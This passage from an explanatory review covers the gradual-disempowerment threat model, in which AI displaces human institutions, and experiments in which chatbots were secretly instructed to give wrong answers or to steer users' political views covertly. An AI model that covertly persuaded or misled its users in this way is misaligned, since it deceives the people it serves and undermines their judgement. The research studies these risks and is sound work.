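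Graham could still turn to the courts, the press or his member of parliament. If no other institution had automated, they would probably help him, and parliament could pay for new caseworkers. The scenario becomes serious when the same change has happened everywhere. By then AI systems draft the laws, which have grown too long for anyone to follow without another AI system. His newspaper has no reporter who understands benefits. Unions might once have gone on strike for him, but few of their members now do work that anyone needs. The government gets most of its revenue from the companies that run the AI systems.

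Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are today but have almost no say in how their country is run. In absolute disempowerment, they could not get necessities because AI-run businesses had outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

AI could also strengthen each of these checks. Graham's own assistant could write his appeal, and a reporter could use AI to compare a million decisions and expose the harsher reading within a week, which no newsroom could have done by hand. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that argue for people's interests as a possible remedy. The scenario therefore depends partly on whether ordinary people get AI systems as good as the ministry's and whether anyone still has to listen to them.

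### Aristocrats, owners and voters

One objection is that people could lose influence to AI systems and still become better off. European aristocrats lost much of their power during the Industrial Revolution, yet their descendants live longer and more comfortably than dukes did in 1750. On this view, people could live on property and investments, as many retired people do now, and rely on the law to protect them from more powerful neighbours.

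But the aristocrats lost power to other people, in an economy that still needed human workers, so an earl who ran out of money could get a job. The courts that protect retired people today are also made up of people who expect to retire. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge that draws the opposite lesson from the same aristocrats, who began with an enormous share of the wealth but did not stay in power once the economy started growing quickly. The analogy shows that people can lose power without becoming poor, but it does not explain why a society with no need for them would keep them comfortable. It also leaves out autonomy. On Raz's account, Graham could have a generous income and still lack autonomy if he had no real say over the terms on which he lived.

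The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people would lose control, and the blogger thezvi quotes and answers his objections in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He expects many people to own AI systems, since powerful ones can already be copied cheaply. He also notes that any individual is already helpless against a united society, but societies very rarely unite against one person. AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to conspire with each other, so he expects "checks and balances forever".

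In reply, thezvi says that competition drives the scenario and that it involves no conspiracy. If every business owner has an AI system that obeys her perfectly, an owner who approves each step will lose to one who tells her system to make money and leaves it alone. Both still own their systems on paper, but only the losing owner makes any decisions. thezvi concedes that no single person or group was ever in control, but argues that human preferences taken together shaped events more than anything else did, and that institutions that strayed too far from them tended to break down.

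This reply is convincing about small, fast decisions but less so about large ones. Shareholders have delegated almost everything to managers for centuries and can still dismiss them, because they can read the accounts and hire auditors. Owners of AI systems could likewise stop approving individual steps and keep the power to replace a system that served them badly. But they would need to tell good results from bad, and they might lose that ability if nobody they trusted still understood the business.

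Voters might keep control in a similar way, by electing governments that use aligned AI, meaning AI that does what the people in charge of it intend. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant. Norway weakens their comparison with rentier states. It has earned vast sums from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, having become a democracy long before it found any. Even thezvi, who agrees with nearly everything else in the argument, doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. But Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, teachers and civil servants, so it does not show what would happen to a democracy that did not need its citizens for anything.

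In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains more generally that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes things worse. They show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas historically people have fought over new technologies and changed their course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

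The complaint is a little overstated, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, and argue that AI-run surveillance and policing could suppress both. Such suppression is a reason to expect resistance to fail late in the process. They say less about why it would fail early, when the ministry still has 5,000 caseworkers who can strike and vote.

A scenario can show that a bad outcome requires no hostile machine or villain, but not how likely the outcome is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual loss of control as a flowchart in which capable AI leads to widespread use, which pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford to live. Any of these steps might not happen, for instance if governments paid people a lasting income, and nobody knows how likely each step is. In 2024 Critch estimated an additional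 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, but that figure is his personal judgement. Measurement would help more, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that they produce and the complexity of new laws.

### A mathematical model of human ability and AI

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, leave politics aside and model something closer to Russell's worry. Their model has three variables:

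- $X$ is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems
- $Y$ is crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill that a person has built up
- $Z$ is the capability of machines

$X$ and $Y$ use a scale like that of an IQ test. In slightly simplified notation, they change over time as follows:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \mu_x + (\beta_x + \omega_x H)\,X + (\gamma_{xy} + \omega_{xy} H)\,Y$$

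$$\frac{dY}{dt} = \mu_y + (\beta_y + \omega_y H)\,Y + (\gamma_{yx} + \omega_{yx} H)\,X$$

The $\mu$ terms are constant inputs. The $\beta$ terms are negative, so each ability fades unless something maintains it. The $\gamma$ terms are positive, because reasoning helps people acquire knowledge ($\gamma_{yx}$) and knowledge helps them reason ($\gamma_{xy}$).

$H$ measures AI's influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). It equals $R^4/(R^4+1)$, where $R$ is the machine score divided by a combined human score. Each $\omega$ sets how much AI at full influence would strengthen or weaken one of the links. Because machine capability changes much faster than human ability, the model always sets it to its ceiling, $Z = K_0 + \kappa_x X + \kappa_y Y$, where $K_0$ is the part that does not depend on human ability.

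The main result is that AI can raise both human abilities, lower both, or raise one and lower the other, depending on the values of $\omega$. For example, AI might make reasoning fade faster but also help people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the help is proportionally smaller than the harm, both abilities fall. If the help is between 1 and 1.89 times as large, knowledge rises and reasoning falls. Above 1.89, both rise, because the extra knowledge supports reasoning enough to make up for the harm.

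In one numerical run, a gradual change ends in collapse. Without AI, reasoning settles at $X = 87.7$ and knowledge at $Y = 104.5$. When AI weakens only the link from reasoning to knowledge, with $\omega_{yx} = -1.5\,\gamma_{yx}$ and $K_0 = 0$, reasoning settles about 12% lower, at 76.8, and knowledge about 20% lower, at 83.3. Both fall further as $K_0$ rises, because people who know less reason less well and therefore learn less. At $K_0 = 11.98$, reasoning has fallen to 50.9 and knowledge to 32.6. Above that value, the equations have no steady state with any knowledge left.

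The collapse happens only if AI's effect is strong. If AI at full influence only cancelled the link ($\omega_{yx} = -1.0\,\gamma_{yx}$), both abilities would fall but would not collapse before machines reached 100, the level of a well-educated adult. The first collapse appears at $-1.234\,\gamma_{yx}$, where AI at full influence would make good reasoning reduce a person's knowledge.

The run is also odd in two ways. The collapse happens at a knowledge score below 40, the bottom of the range that Jolakoski and colleagues elsewhere treat as interpretable. The machine score also falls, from about 43 at the start of the run to about 33 at the collapse, because the equation for $Z$ ties machines to human ability. In the model, AI's influence grows mainly because people decline faster than machines do, which hardly resembles what has happened to AI so far.

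Very little in the model comes from measurement:

| Quantity | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|
| Human scores without AI | An illustration of normal ageing from 20 to 60, not a population estimate |
| $\mu$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ | One set of values, among many, that fits the illustration |
| Machine score of 51.9 | A calculation from one leading AI model's benchmark results |
| $\kappa_x$ and $\kappa_y$ | Chosen to reproduce that machine score |
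| The formula for $H$ | An assumption |
| Every $\omega$, the effect of AI on people | Varied by hand, because nobody has measured it |

Even the machine score depends on how the results are added up. Leaving out two categories of long-term memory, on which the AI model did badly, raises $H$ from 0.08 to 0.21. The threshold for collapse also depends on the assumption that constant inputs supply 13% of what maintains people's knowledge. If they supply 30%, the threshold moves from $-1.234$ to $-1.866$. Data on ageing cannot determine which percentage is right.

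Jolakoski and colleagues say they know of no multi-year record of human abilities under sustained AI use, which is needed to estimate $\omega$. Without one, the model shows only that a smooth decline could turn into a sudden one if abilities support each other in this way. It cannot predict whether or when this will happen.

### What would make the loss permanent

A society that has lost a skill can often relearn it. If the ministry regretted its decision, it could hire 500 trainees and have them work through old files, perhaps with an AI tutor. The loss would be permanent only if something prevented this retraining.

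One obstacle is that the ministry has to keep paying people while its trainees learn. If it switched the system off, millions of claimants would go without money, a small version of Kaczynski's point that turning off the machines would amount to suicide. The ministry could avoid this by gradually moving claims back to human caseworkers, if some experienced ones remained. If none did, the trainees would have to learn from the system's decisions and would have no independent way to spot its mistakes.

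In the mathematical model, recovery slows before it becomes impossible. After a disturbance, human abilities take about 28 years to mostly recover when $K_0$ is 2 units below the threshold, and 431 years when it is 0.005 units below. A real society might show a similar warning sign, such as retraining programmes that take longer each time, although the model is too simple to predict this.

Lack of power is probably a greater obstacle to reversal than lack of skill. Even if people knew how to run the ministry, they would need some way to make the government let them. If the government did not need their work, taxes or military service, and could stop protests before they began, those who wanted to change course would have nothing to bargain with. A country that went back to slower human decisions might also fall behind rivals that did not. Reversal might then require an international agreement,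 which would be harder to reach the more each government relied on AI.

People may pass the point of recovery long before they suffer much. thezvi quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who estimated in early 2025 that human extinction was 10 to 20 years away but that an irrecoverable loss of control could come within one to five. thezvi adds that the point of no return might already have passed with the release of r1, a Chinese AI model that anyone could download. Neither explains how an observer could tell. The obstacles described above are easier to check, because a government can find out how many people could still do a job unaided and how long it would take to train more.

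### Reserving some work for people

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe a system that divides large jobs into tasks and assigns them to AI agents and people. By default, such a system would give people only the rare, difficult cases, which would recreate the problem Bainbridge saw in control rooms. They suggest that the system should "perhaps occasionally" give people tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, purely to maintain their skills. The system could also require experts to write down their reasons for a decision, or to list how it might go wrong, so that they stay mentally engaged.

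For junior staff, they suggest a system that tracks what each person can do and assigns tasks slightly beyond it. An AI would supply templates and do part of the work at first, then withdraw its help as the person improved. At the ministry, a trainee might begin with simple claims and a template, and two years later decide difficult ones alone. An experienced caseworker might get one file in twenty without the system's draft. Comparing her decisions with the system's would show the ministry whether her judgement was getting worse.

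Tomašev and colleagues propose this design but report no trial of it, so nobody knows whether one file in twenty would be enough. People would take longer to decide claims and might make more mistakes, and claimants like Graham would bear the consequences. A ministry short of money would be tempted to drop the practice files first. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents in competitive markets to skip expensive safety checks unless rules forbid it, and the same pressure would apply to practice for humans. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's role as mostly stopgaps, because the more people lose by keeping to a limit, the more reason they have to get round it.

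The proposal does more to preserve the caseworkers' skill than their power. It could maintain a group of people who know how to decide claims, without whom the ministry could not return to human decision-making. But if the caseworkers went on strike against the minister's harsher reading of the rules, they would hold up only one claim in twenty.

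## Experiments on whether people keep their own judgement

A caseworker who checks an AI's drafts protects claimants only if she rejects the bad ones. Her approvals are weak evidence that she does, because a caseworker who studies every draft and one who approves them all unread will both approve the good ones. Psychologists can tell the two apart by secretly controlling whether an AI's advice is right and counting how often people follow it when it is wrong.

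### Puzzles with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested for cognitive surrender by giving 1,372 people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. The test's best-known question asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents, but most people think of ten cents first. They can spot the mistake without special knowledge if they are patient enough to check.

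In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult an on-screen chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o). Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, picked at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident explanation.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
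| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave summarise this as a gain of 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and a loss of 15 (14.3 in the table) when it was wrong. These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. When people consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, even though about half of the available advice was wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

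The figure of 80% overstates the damage. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to reach by themselves, and those working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many people who "followed" the chatbot would have given the same answer anyway. A better estimate divides the 14.3 points lost by the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot when it was wrong. Assuming that the chatbot made no difference when people left it closed, this gives about 27 correct answers lost per 100 consultations, which is still a large loss on puzzles that anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

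Following wrong advice also doesn't always mean that people have given up their own judgement. A participant who read the chatbot's explanation twice and found it convincing counts the same as one who copied the answer without thinking.

People who said they trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking followed them less often. But nobody assigned people their level of trust, so these correlations cannot show that making people more suspicious would help them resist wrong answers. General suspicion would also lead them to reject good advice.

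### When deferring is the better bet

The same results can be used to work out how reliable a chatbot has to be before access to it improves people's answers. Let $p$ be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, and suppose that the gain of 25 points and the loss of 15 stay the same whatever $p$ is. Access then changes average accuracy, in percentage points, by

$$25p - 15(1-p) = 40p - 15.$$

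This is positive when $p$ is above 15/40, or 37.5% (about 36% using the unrounded percentages). A chatbot that was right half the time, roughly as in the experiment, would add 5 points, and one that was right 90% of the time would add 21.

People could benefit from an adviser that is usually wrong because they also got most of these puzzles wrong when working alone. Bad advice therefore often had no correct answer to replace. People also rejected wrong advice somewhat more often than right advice. Someone who copied every answer would have an accuracy of $p$, which would be an improvement once the chatbot did better than the 45.8% she would score alone.

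The gain and the loss would probably vary with the chatbot's accuracy. After a month with a chatbot that was wrong six times in ten, people would presumably stop trusting it, whereas they might hardly check one that was wrong once in a hundred. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although some, such as a missed tumour, are worse than others. Still, ordinary chatbots reliably solve puzzles like the bat and ball, so a person who is used to trusting them is not being foolish. Shaw and Nave say that surrender "is not inherently irrational".

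However, accuracy does not settle whether someone has kept her autonomy. Suppose two people each use a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. One tested it on puzzles she could already solve and still checks an answer now and then. The other has never wondered whether it is any good. They hand in the same answers, but only the first would notice if an update made the chatbot worse. On accounts of autonomy that require a person to respond to reasons, only she is in charge of her answers, since he was just lucky that the chatbot he trusted was accurate.

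People followed correct advice only 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice, so they were not very good at telling the two apart. This gap is better evidence of whether they kept their own judgement than their score is.

### Saying "I don't know"

Judgement includes deciding that one does not know enough to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people seldom write about online so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent an answer. Participants could always decline to answer.

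| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: chatbot answers prepared in advance | 44% | 3% |
| 2: people also rate their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 4: AI answer appears without a request | 35% | 1% |

These figures come from people who had no financial stake in their answers. In the same conditions, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and those with AI 9.2%. In the second experiment, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

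Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's new readiness to answer cannot have been sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. This does not quite follow. Whether it is sensible to rely on an adviser depends on what people have reason to expect from it, and participants had no warning that this chatbot was so bad at film trivia. Three better-known models that the researchers tried often got the questions right, except for the hardest one. Someone who looks up a fact in an encyclopedia also stops saying "I don't know", and a misprint in the entry would not mean she had lost her judgement.

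Because the number of correct answers fell, some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. If the chatbot had only filled gaps in their knowledge, they would have got as many right as before and added some wrong answers. The experiments cannot show whether people would become as unwilling to decline to answer if the AI were usually right, or whether that unwillingness would then be a fault.

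It is also unclear how much good judgement the people without AI showed. The researchers counted "I don't know", blank answers and random typing all as declining to answer. Participants earned a base payment of 30 pence, and some may not have tried very hard.

In the last experiment, people who were automatically shown an AI-written answer were just as unlikely to decline as people who had chosen to ask for one. This matters to anyone who hopes to protect their judgement by not asking an AI, because search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the results, whether or not the user wants one.

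### Paying people to be right

Little depended on the answers in these tasks, so people may have been lazy. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and changed nothing if they declined to answer. Under this rule, participants gain money on average by answering only if they are more than 50% likely to be right.

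In the third experiment, a reminder of the rule appeared with every question. People with money at stake asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. They also got more questions right (16% compared with 11%) and declined more often (8% compared with 2%). Without AI, people with the same money at stake declined 41% of the time. The researchers found no significant sign that AI weakened the effect of money on declining in any of the three experiments that tested this, although they had predicted that it would.

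Money did little to reduce misplaced confidence. In the second experiment, people who had access to AI and had money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 but got only 17% of the questions right. Their mistake was overestimating what they knew, since answering was a reasonable bet given how sure they were.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told people immediately whether each answer was right. People who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed 92% of its right answers, compared with 88% in the other group. So they were better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious of all the chatbot's advice.

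This is the best evidence in these experiments that people who surrender have not lost the ability to judge, but it is less clear how an employer could use it. The experiment combined money with feedback, so we cannot tell which of them helped. Immediate feedback is also rare outside a laboratory. Ruth may learn months later that she missed a tumour, and Graham will never find out how the other treatment would have gone.

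Wrong advice also reduced accuracy more in the motivated group. Without rewards or feedback, people got 42% of puzzles right alone and 31% when the chatbot was wrong, a drop of 12 points before rounding. With rewards and feedback, they got 64% right alone and 46% when it was wrong, a drop of 19 points before rounding. By the calculation used above, the break-even is about 31% for the first group and 53% for the second, because people who do better alone need a better adviser. These two break-even figures are rough, since each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot.

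Time pressure had the opposite effect to rewards. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people working alone got 33% right, compared with 47% with no time limit. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those with 30 seconds still got 71% right when the chatbot was correct, but only 12% when it was wrong. If Ruth has to get through four times as many scans, she has more to gain from a good system and less chance of catching its mistakes.

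When the advice was wrong, people rejected it and gave the correct answer 20% of the time across all three experiments, 37% with rewards and feedback, and 6% under time pressure.

### Consultants and a task beyond the machine

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* gave 758 management consultants realistic business tasks, which are much closer to skilled work than puzzles and film trivia. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us* (2026), the study first appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and was published in a journal in March 2026. The consultants used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three years before the journal publication, in March 2023.

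On 18 tasks that the researchers chose to suit the AI, consultants who used it got more done, worked faster and produced better answers than those who didn't. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reports an improvement in performance of up to 40%. The researchers chose another problem because it was beyond the AI, and on that one consultants with access to the AI were less likely to reach the correct solution than those without.

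MIT Sloan correctly gives that drop as 19 percentage points, but *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that consultants with AI were 19% less likely to be right, which would be a smaller loss. If 80% of consultants would have solved the problem without AI, for instance, a drop of 19 points would leave 61%, and a drop of 19% would leave about 65%.

Tsipursky thinks the trial shows that help which works well on familiar tasks can mislead people on a task that only looks similar. He points out that it does not show that anyone lost professional knowledge. The consultants could not tell where the AI's competence ended, and their good experience with it elsewhere did not help them. But this part of the trial used a single problem, which the researchers picked because GPT-4 failed at it. Newer models may well solve it, and the trial does not show how often consultants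 now meet a problem that their AI cannot handle.

The same limitation applies to every experiment that relies on wrong advice. The results show what happens after an AI has made an error, but estimating the harm in ordinary use also requires knowing how often it makes them. If an AI gives one wrong answer in 100 and people follow 80% of its wrong answers, they will adopt about eight wrong answers in every 1,000.

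People may, however, catch a smaller share of rare errors than of common ones. The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited suggest that attention fades when almost nothing goes wrong. A laboratory chatbot that is wrong half the time could therefore make people look more alert than they would be with a good system at work. But a person earning 30 pence for film trivia has much less reason to check than Ruth does when a patient's life may depend on it. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger.

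A task that lasts a few minutes also can't show whether surrender becomes a habit. Someone misled by a chatbot on Monday may be more careful on Tuesday, or may have forgotten about it. Finding out what people can still do without the AI takes a different kind of experiment, in which they later take a test alone.

### Persuasion by people and by machines

In the experiments so far, the AI gave people an answer but didn't argue for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of AI arguments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

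The human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

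| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while a conversation with an AI increased it by about 21 pence.

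The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

An autonomous person ought to be able to change their mind after hearing a good argument, so autonomy depends on whether the persuasion worked through the person's reasoning or bypassed it. The results on this point are troubling. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. They had reasons for changing their minds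 but could not tell which were true, and they had little time to check because a new message arrived as soon as they answered the last one.

This does not prove that the number of claims alone persuades people. The slower AI differed in speed and length as well as in the number of claims, and the link between claims and persuasion is a correlation across 13 group averages. The number of claims also predicted how persuasive the human speakers were, so the problem is not limited to AI.

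When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in persuasion experiments finish the conversation because researchers pay them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot could persuade people who talked to it about whatever they liked. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against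 their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

The others had an ordinary version. At the end, some of these people had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same policy. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to detect and about a tenth the size of the open one.

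One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition. People whose earlier conversations offered more chances received more than twice as many covert arguments, but their views did not change any more than those of the rest.

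The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect straight after it ended, while people might have seen a covert argument weeks before the final survey. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such effects fade. Timing does not explain most of the difference, however. Among people who had given the chatbot an opportunity to make its covert argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was about three times its overall size, but still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

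Some users seem to have sensed the steering. Those with the covert version rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, by a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that a company would lose some users if it tried to steer them. But over the eight weeks, people with the covert version sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted it just as much.

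A determined company might have more influence if it trained a model to persuade, fed it slanted sources or let it argue more forcefully, although the company would also be easier to catch. But the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect even smaller effects in a heated election. These results make it much less likely that a company could swing an election just by secretly adding an instruction to its chatbot.

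These findings are less reassuring about personal questions. Covert persuasion failed largely because people rarely talked to the chatbot about anything close to basic income. Graham brings up his marriage himself and may talk about it for an hour. If the assistant leaned towards one answer, his conversation would resemble the openly persuasive one that moved people by 21 points, except that nobody would have told him the assistant was trying to persuade him.

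## Experiments on learning, skill and persistence

To measure unaided performance, researchers randomly assign some people to work with an AI for a while, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. People who have used AI might do worse for three reasons. A trainee who joined a radiology department after the AI system arrived may never have learned to read a scan, and would need teaching. An experienced radiologist may have forgotten how, and would need practice. Another may still be able to read a difficult scan but give up after a minute because he is used to getting an answer at once, and would need a reason to make the effort.

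A low score alone does not show whether people who used AI lost a skill, stopped trying, or just practised less than the comparison group. To show forgetting, researchers have to know that people had the skill beforehand and lost more of it than people who worked without AI. To show that people stopped trying, researchers have to record when they give up. The AI group can also score lower without getting worse at anything, because the comparison group has usually spent the session practising.

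### Fractions and a skip button

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-5) beside the problems. The researchers had given it every solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

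Participants got no extra reward for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones, and they could press a button to skip any problem. Since they could guess without penalty, Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign that they had stopped trying.

| Experiment | Solved after AI help | Solved without AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
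| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in test scores in the first experiment is probably too large. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers. In total, exclusions reduced the AI group only from 191 to 185, while the comparison group fell from 163 to 120 and lost many of its weakest members. If everyone removed would have failed all three test problems, both full groups would have averaged about 55%, leaving no gap. That assumption is too harsh, but the calculation shows that the first experiment proves little on its own.

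The second experiment fixed this. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers used only those problems to decide whom to exclude for poor maths. Each group lost about 12% of its members. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019). The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

The third experiment used practice questions from the reading section of the SAT, an American college entrance test. People answered five with or without the chatbot and then three alone. The AI group again solved fewer and skipped more, and this time both differences were significant. (An answer in under five seconds counted as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time.)

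Skipping explains only part of the lower scores. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, and the others solved about 83%. In the reading experiment, the figures were roughly 83% and 90%. The people who had used AI may have put less effort into the problems they attempted, or they may have missed out on practice. The comparison group in the second experiment had just worked through 11 fraction problems by hand, while many people in the AI group had copied the answers. Forgetting is the least likely explanation, since people rarely forget how to subtract fractions within ten minutes.

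Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone starts to feel harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't learn what they can do. The experiments tested neither idea. People may have been annoyed to lose their helper when they had nothing to gain by carrying on. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to account for this by giving the comparison group a sidebar and then removing it too. But the sidebar only showed three solutions people had already seen, so losing it was not much like losing an AI that does the work.

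At the end of the second experiment, people with the chatbot reported how they had used it.

| Use of the chatbot | Share of the AI group | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| (Comparison group, no chatbot) | – | 77% | 7% |

The harm was concentrated among people who asked for answers. Asking for answers may not have caused the harm, because people chose how to use the chatbot. Someone who wanted to finish quickly would be likely both to ask for answers and to skip problems later. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems were a poor measure of patience.

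The people who ignored the chatbot did the same unaided work as the comparison group, yet they solved 12 points more of the test problems. They were probably keener or more able to begin with, in ways that the pretest missed, rather than made better at fractions by an unused chatbot on the screen. Similar differences could separate people who asked for hints from people who asked for answers, which is another reason for caution in comparing those two groups.

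### Engineers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a skill that people need for their jobs. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, in a task that resembled an online tutorial. Everyone got a problem description and starter code, but one group also had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

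Engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer correct answers, though the AI company Anthropic describes it as 17% lower in its summary of the trial. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

None of the engineers knew Trio beforehand, so this is a clear case of never learning a skill rather than losing one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them, which may be how they learned. Finding errors is also a skill engineers need to supervise an AI that writes code, so the trial supports part of Bainbridge's worry about operators who never run the plant by hand.

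Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted those with AI into six groups:

| What the engineers did | Number | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
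| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 engineers who used AI to understand the code averaged about 69% on the quiz, slightly above those who had no AI. The other 12 AI users averaged about 33%. Engineers who kept asking the AI to fix their errors learned least and took longest. These groups are tiny, though, and the engineers chose how to use the AI. Better programmers may ask better questions, and would probably have done better on the quiz anyway. The quiz came straight after the task, and nobody checked whether the slower learners would catch up after a month of using Trio.

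### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

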